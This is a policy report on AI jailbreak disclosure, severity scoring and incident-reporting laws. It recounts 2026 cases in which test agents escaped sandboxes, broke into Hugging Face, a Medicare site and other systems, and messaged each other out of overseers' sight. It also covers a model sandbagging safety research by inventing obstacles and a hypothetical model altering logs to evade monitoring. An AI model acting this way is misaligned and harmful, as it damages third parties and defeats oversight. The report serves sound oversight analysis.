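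Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It also promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. This last promise comes closest to filling the gap exposed in June, but it is voluntary, has no deadline, does not define "significant", and does not require Anthropic to tell the public.

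Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. If Dana had found a cyber jailbreak instead of a biology one, she could have warned all three companies without risking a breach of contract, though Anthropic would not have paid her. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in terms to outside pressure after the Fable 5 order, and the timing supports their explanation.

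### How to score a jailbreak

Cyber Jailbreak Severity, the draft scale Anthropic published in July, has five levels, from CJS-0 for merely informative findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor adds up the scores on four factors to get an initial level. The assessor may then raise that level, for example if the developer has no fix available soon, but may not lower it.

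The most important factor is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. If it adds nothing, the assessor records CJS-0 without scoring the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would be serious if it let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak today would get CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

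The Amazon finding would also get CJS-0 by this method if Anthropic's comparison with other models was correct, but it would score much higher if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon. The two sides could therefore have used the scale to identify what they needed to test, but they could not have settled their dispute without testers they both trusted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but warn that companies have an incentive to understate severity when they grade jailbreaks of their own models.

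Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also means that if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe. The comparison is a fair measure of the extra danger from a single jailbreak, but it would be a poor way to decide how safe the industry should be.

There are now several competing scales:

| Scale | What raises the score | Status |
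|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Gain in capability, breadth, ease of turning it into an attack, ease of obtaining it | Draft published in July 2026 |
| CNAS's proposal | Breadth, success in longer conversations and agent tasks, danger of what it unlocks, spread | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum's framework | Gain in capability, scope, ease of deployment | Proposed in November 2026 |
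| 0DIN's JEF score | Share of vendors and models affected, flexibility across subjects, danger of the answers | Used in 0DIN's own bounty program |

The last of these, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, shows how much the choice of factors matters. It gives a score out of 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of tested vendors affected and 15% on the share of tested models. A jailbreak that works on everything tested, as Inception nearly did, can score four points regardless of how dangerous the answers are. Anthropic's scale gives no direct credit for working on rival products.

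The Frontier Model Forum's proposal has the best chance of becoming common practice because the Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. But it was still a proposal in November, and late that month Anthropic was still calling its own scale an early draft. There is no public sign that governments or the industry as a whole have adopted either one.

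### Who would run the tests

CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. The agencies would receive each report, reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The government would then choose a response based on that severity, ranging from asking for a fix to limiting access to verified users or, in the worst cases, withdrawing the model. The agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

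Under the CNAS proposal, Fable 5 would have been compared with other models before Commerce sent its letter in June. Instead, Anthropic made the comparison afterwards. The decision might still have been the same, because the proposal would leave the choice of response to the government. The proposal also would not have required Amazon to report the finding.

The CNAS proposal would also have the agencies authorize public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. If finders needed that permission, they would have less freedom than CISA gives people who report flaws in federal agencies' systems, and officials could delay the release of findings that embarrassed the government or a company it favored.

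Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead give the job to an independent organization modeled on the CERT Coordination Center. The new organization would grade reports, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help finders publish after a limited waiting period. Participating companies would fund the rewards. Their plan would protect publication better than the CNAS plan, but the organization could not make a company join or fix anything.

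## Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own systems in 2026

Amazon's researchers could take their finding about Fable 5 to the government because they had the evidence. When a model misbehaves during its developer's own tests, the developer may be the only one with evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic learned from their own records that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. By mid-August OpenAI also knew that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. In the cases where the dates are public, the companies told the affected organizations between one day and about a month after learning of the break-ins.

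| Incident (all in 2026) | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | July 11–13 | July 19–20, after missed signs from May onwards | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April, exact dates unknown | July 24 | July 27, but it had not reached one organization by July 30 | July 30 |
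| Anthropic's fourth incident | January, exact date unknown | August, exact date unknown | Unknown, but by September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the Australian government |
| OpenAI's list of 19 cases | Mostly May and June | No single date, but months later for two critical cases | No single date | Six in mid-September, all 19 by October 16 |

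### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the first of these incidents public on July 16. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data.

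On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that AI agents had saved, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models had escaped from the isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

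OpenAI published this two days after the alert, before it had finished investigating, and made corrections as it learned more. A week later it added that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly, but its choice was limited. Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might well have named OpenAI if the company had said nothing.

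OpenAI's later technical report also revealed that staff had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, the software that supplied them with approved code packages. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline and reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog, the next day. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

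OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It reported the software flaw within a day because coordinated disclosure is routine for security staff. The agents' behavior was less familiar, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. A legal duty to report incidents might not have helped in June, because the people on call did not think an incident was occurring.

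### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on July 23 and by July 24 had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. They eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

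All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, it uploaded malicious software to a public library of code packages, and 15 real systems ran it.

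This is better evidence for voluntary disclosure than the Hugging Face case. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret. It also shows an advantage of telling the public as well as a regulator, because a confidential report from OpenAI might never have prompted Anthropic to look.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explained that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It added that the company's recent security work had overlooked some tests, especially those run by outside firms.

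The July search had also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for an independent investigation that METR had agreed to conduct. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case as severe. Without the outside investigation, Anthropic might have found the January incident later or not at all.

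### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic placed more of the blame on its models as its investigation continued. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. On August 31, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but also cited the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

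On September 9 Anthropic withdrew part of its original explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based mainly on what Claude had written. Staff had since rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious software, from various points in the incident. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

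Two other details changed between Anthropic's July and September posts. In July Anthropic had taken some comfort that its newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most of the later reruns the same model continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. The September post also revealed that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had described stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows, but no deletions. Anthropic may have privately told the affected company more than the July post disclosed.

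Anthropic attributed the weakness of its preliminary analysis to wanting to disclose quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete account of the causes, which took weeks of experiments to improve, but a weaker one for defending Claude's beliefs as reasonable before doing those experiments. A company can report within days what its model did and whom it affected, then explain why once it knows.

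### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about a less serious break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days later.

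OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The company described what its model had read, reported no sign that the model had accessed personal information, and offered a briefing, so it was not hiding the break-in. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials did not hear about it for nine days.

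The government therefore caused some of the delay, though far less than OpenAI did. The size of OpenAI's review may explain why it took until August to find the breach, but not the next four weeks of delay, since Anthropic took three days to notify the organizations its models had attacked. The delay also put Australia at risk. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability was real, so an ordinary criminal could have exploited it all summer.

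Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24 after speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the form of the notice was also unacceptable. The report dates the breach to July 18, which is probably a mistake for June 18, still the date in the United States when the agent got in.

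The government closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information the agent had obtained, which has since become public, as "not particularly sensitive". The politicians were more alarmed that an agent had broken in without anyone asking it to, and that Australia's security agencies had not noticed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also raised the case in a speech to the United Nations, and that OpenAI's agents might have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

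### OpenAI's list of cases

OpenAI began systematically publishing reports of misbehaving agents only after outsiders exposed an undisclosed episode. On September 4, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It promised a framework within weeks for reporting such behavior.

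The researchers could reconstruct the episode because the wiki kept a history of its deleted pages. Outsiders rarely have this kind of evidence. If the agents had left their messages only on OpenAI's servers, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody outside the company could have found them.

The framework followed in mid-September and covers agents that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first six reports under the framework. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 6 that Altman expected to disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public.

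Ten days later OpenAI published four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, which brought the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of the four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Altman may still have been right, because the Hugging Face break-in may have been worse than either critical incident. But the new disclosures show why a company's assurance about incidents it has not yet published is hard to evaluate.

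The list is still an improvement, because researchers and customers can learn from it about behavior that caused little measurable harm. Companies seldom publicize such behavior, and laws on incidents tend to omit it. However, OpenAI can change the framework and assigns the severity ratings itself.

### Did any law require notice?

Two sets of reporting rules were already in place when OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents. A California law gave developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A European Union code of practice set deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its practices aligned with both the law and the code.

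It is less clear whether either applied. The Hugging Face break-in may fall under the European five-day deadline, but it fits poorly with California's definition, which mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concluded that the wiki episode did not fit neatly into any European category. Australia's data breach rules cover personal information, which OpenAI and the government both say the agent did not obtain.

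Neither OpenAI's announcement of July 21 nor Anthropic's of July 30 cites a legal duty to disclose. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is being open in order to share lessons with the industry. Either company could still have filed a report privately, because reports under the European code go to the authorities rather than the public.

Officials do not appear to have accused either company of breaking a reporting law. According to The Next Web, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be kept. In Australia, Albanese called OpenAI's notice late and unacceptable but did not call it illegal. He said an inquiry would consider criminal charges over the breach itself, not the late notice. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system gains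 access without human involvement.

A reporting duty with a short deadline would probably have helped Australia, since OpenAI had recorded the breach weeks before it sent the email. It would have helped less with Anthropic's January incident. The European deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not read its logs can leave an incident unreported for months without missing a deadline. To close that gap, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their tests.

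### What companies reveal in their risk reports

Companies also publish findings that would probably have stayed secret otherwise. Anthropic has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The second report, in August 2026, revealed that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) also notes that someone had gained improper access to a model Anthropic had not released.

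The admission about the filters is embarrassing for a company that pays outsiders to get past its biology safeguards, because a contractor on those platforms could have avoided the filters without a jailbreak. A law that covered only incidents would not have required the company to disclose the gap unless someone had used it to cause harm.

OpenAI also volunteered an unflattering finding in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research without admitting it. When OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items if the work was described as capabilities research, but only about 10% if it was described as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company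 could not identify the exact cause.

Both examples suggest that companies sometimes disclose problems that outsiders were not about to expose. They do not show how much the companies leave out. The best evidence on that comes from METR, which has seen unpublished versions of Anthropic's reports.

Early in 2026 METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and marked each with a footnote. METR (2026) thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It found most of Anthropic's reasons for withholding the passages accurate, but said that one withheld as intellectual property was merely commercially sensitive, and that another withheld for public safety also concerned the company's operational security.

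METR's October review of the August risk report was much less reassuring. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

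There may have been good reasons to withhold those examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omissions affected a central question in the report, and anyone who read only the public version would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. An outside reviewer can correct that impression only if the company gives it the unpublished evidence and lets it publish its conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access for its investigation of the four hacking incidents, including to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

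## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and bills in Congress

State laws are starting to limit AI companies' choice about what they disclose. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain incidents to the state and publish summaries of their risk assessments. New York and Illinois will require much the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits in 2028. But none of the three laws protects Dana, and all of them define a reportable incident so narrowly that a company could learn of Dana's jailbreak without having to tell anyone.

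### What companies must publish

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and convened experts to propose a new policy. A California State Assembly analysis describes the resulting bill, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, New York's governor later signed an amendment that brought the state's RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Digital Policy Alert records that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

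California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The reporting duty doesn't cover models trained with less computing power, however dangerous they are. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

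Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside testers, and identify and respond to serious incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally describe and justify each redaction. Developers also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

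A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This gives some legal force to the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company's framework set a two-week deadline for answering jailbreak reports, the state could penalize the company for missing it. A company can avoid that risk by leaving the deadline out, so the rule may discourage specific promises.

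| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe it happened |
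| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What stays out of public records | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| First anonymized summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
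| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that could soon kill or badly injure someone.

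Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so someone harmed by an unreported incident could not claim them under these laws.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws use the same list of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
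- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

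None of these laws would require a developer to report Dana's universal jailbreak, because it has hurt nobody and the model has not deceived its developer. They would not require a report even if the jailbreak reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon.

The answer might be the same even if a poisoner used the jailbreak to kill ten people. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" most naturally means harm on the scale the laws describe, and ten deaths fall well short of that. The rule on loss of control would not apply either, because the model did what its user asked. A state could still argue that any harm is enough if the original risk was large enough. New York's new office may be able to settle the question there, because it can write regulations to implement the act.

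The laws might still limit what the company says in public. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The company could hardly ignore Dana's report and then claim that it knew of no way around its biology safeguards, but it could avoid the subject.

Deception is the only event on the list that does not require harm. Suppose staff testing a model's coding ability discover that it altered its activity logs to hide that it had bypassed a restriction. The model has deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, and the test was not designed to elicit this. All three laws would require a report if the behavior also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it could argue that altering logs during a coding test does not show a materially higher risk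 of 50 deaths.

If the company had instead built a test to see whether the model would tamper with its logs, it would not have to report the same behavior. This exception is reasonable because safety teams try to provoke bad behavior every day, and a state office could not use thousands of reports of successful provocations. But a dedicated test may provide the clearest evidence that a model can evade its monitors, and the public would then depend on whatever the company put in its risk summaries.

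The deadlines matter most when staff may argue for days about what they have found. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by putting off a decision. New York uses the same test alongside the developer's own determination that an incident occurred.

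An agent that breaks into a third party's computers would usually not be reportable either. Suppose it copies some files, hurts nobody and causes $200,000 of damage. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage is 5,000 times too small. The agent may have escaped its developer's control, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that met the deception test. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 would therefore be hard to classify as reportable under any of these laws, even though most people would expect an incident law to cover such events.

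The reports that the three laws require go to the state. None of the laws requires the developer to tell the owner of the computers, who may have to rely on other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data.

### What the laws leave to the company

None of the three laws mentions bug bounties, safe harbors or outside researchers who report flaws. The closest thing to a reporting channel at the company is a requirement that each transparency report include a way to contact the developer. An ordinary contact form would probably be enough, and the laws do not require anyone to reply to messages sent through it.

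Each state must also give members of the public a way to report a critical safety incident, but its officials only have to review reports from developers. Anyone who files a report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which Dana could not do for a jailbreak that no one had used.

So the company still decides whether to accept Dana's report, when to reply, whether to fix the flaw, whether to suspend her account and how much to pay her, if anything. It can also require a non-disclosure agreement. A 2020 CISA directive has required federal agencies to answer outside reports and promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, so legislators had a precedent for regulating at least part of this relationship.

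Without new legislation, New York's office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might, for example, ask developers to publish how many outside reports they receive and how quickly they respond. This power seems much less likely to let the office create a safe harbor or set the price of a bounty.

### Protection for employees who speak up

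California gives a company's own safety staff rights that Dana does not have. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The company may not retaliate against the employee for disclosing it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure.

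California's whistleblower protection for AI safety staff limits non-disclosure agreements, but it does not cover telling a journalist, an outside researcher or the public. Its list of protected recipients also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. Illinois avoids this omission by naming its own agency as a protected recipient. California's general whistleblower law may fill some of the gaps, and it also protects employees outside the safety team who report violations of the law.

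Large developers in both states must let safety staff report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally.

California makes it easier for employees to win retaliation cases in court. An employee must show that retaliation by the company probably contributed to what happened to them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The whistleblower section of the Illinois law has none of these rules, but the law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting a violation in good faith.

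The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protections among the main differences between California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act has none, so New York employees would have to rely on other laws.

These protections help most when an employee knows that a company has ignored or failed to report a dangerous finding. They help less when the finding is serious but not catastrophic. For example, an employee might learn that her company has gone a year without fixing a jailbreak that only helps users write phishing emails. SB 53 may not protect her unless the company has also broken the law, for instance by misleading the public or violating its own framework.

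### The Illinois audits

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

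This would remove some of the control that Anthropic had over METR's review, because the company could not skip a year or withhold an unfavorable conclusion. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks and public reports, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that closely follows a weak framework could pass.

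The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. An auditor may still be able to examine incident handling, because the company must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must then follow that framework. If the company has committed there to reviewing the relevant logs, the audit could reveal a neglected log like the one in which Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed.

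Developers may have auditors well before 2028. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### California's first year

New York and Illinois cannot enforce incident reporting until their laws take effect. California's law has been in force for almost a year, but it has not yet required the state to publish anything about incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, in aggregate and without identifying details. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both annual reports go to the legislature and the governor.

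Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how well the reporting system works. A company can file a report without announcing it, and the report is exempt from public records requests. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and has sued OpenAI over its safety claims, but neither action shows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check those disclosures. The report says California will need to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident makes this difficult. If almost nothing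 short of a catastrophe counts, the state may receive very few reports, and legislators could mistake the lack of reports for evidence that models are safe.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Three federal bills would go further than the state laws, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

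The FRONTIER Act has been under discussion the longest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that under that draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, and the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk did not have to come from a single incident.

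A definition like that could cover a break-in by an AI agent before anyone is hurt, and perhaps a dangerous jailbreak. But the draft left out deception, the one event that the state laws cover even when it harms no one. A developer might have had to report a break-in to the federal government but a deceptive model only to the states. Congress could easily avoid this by including both break-ins and deception.

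Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would presumably have to disclose its test results to get approval, which would give it a stronger reason to be forthcoming than a $1 million penalty would. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organizations for testing. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent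 monitors inside every AI company to evaluate and report risks.

The SAFE AI Act would change disclosure the most because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release, so officials could see some findings without waiting for a report. This might have helped in July, when OpenAI's own staff missed the signs that their models were getting onto the internet. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give companies a financial reason to prevent break-ins, but they might also worry that disclosing one would help the victim sue.

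The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They are probably right, given how much happened between June and December 2026.

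Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills before Congress and do not mention any protection or payment for outside finders. The bills seem to rely on official or approved evaluators to find flaws. That would be a large improvement on company testing alone, but it might do little for Dana.

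### Cost, secrecy and conflicting rules

The state laws keep the burden of reporting small, though companies might object to it, especially during an emergency when the people who understand the problem are busy fixing it. An incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and an explanation of why the event qualifies, and the company can amend it later. OpenAI published a much fuller account of the Hugging Face break-in two days after its alert. California's legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so that part of the law should add little work for them.

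The audits will cost more, and New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for running the states' programs. But these duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. At that threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. It is easier to argue that the penalties are too small to change a large company's behavior than that they are ruinous.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A detailed incident report could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and companies may write more candidly if the public won't read their reports. California lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies, but the officials must first strongly consider the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar power in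 New York.

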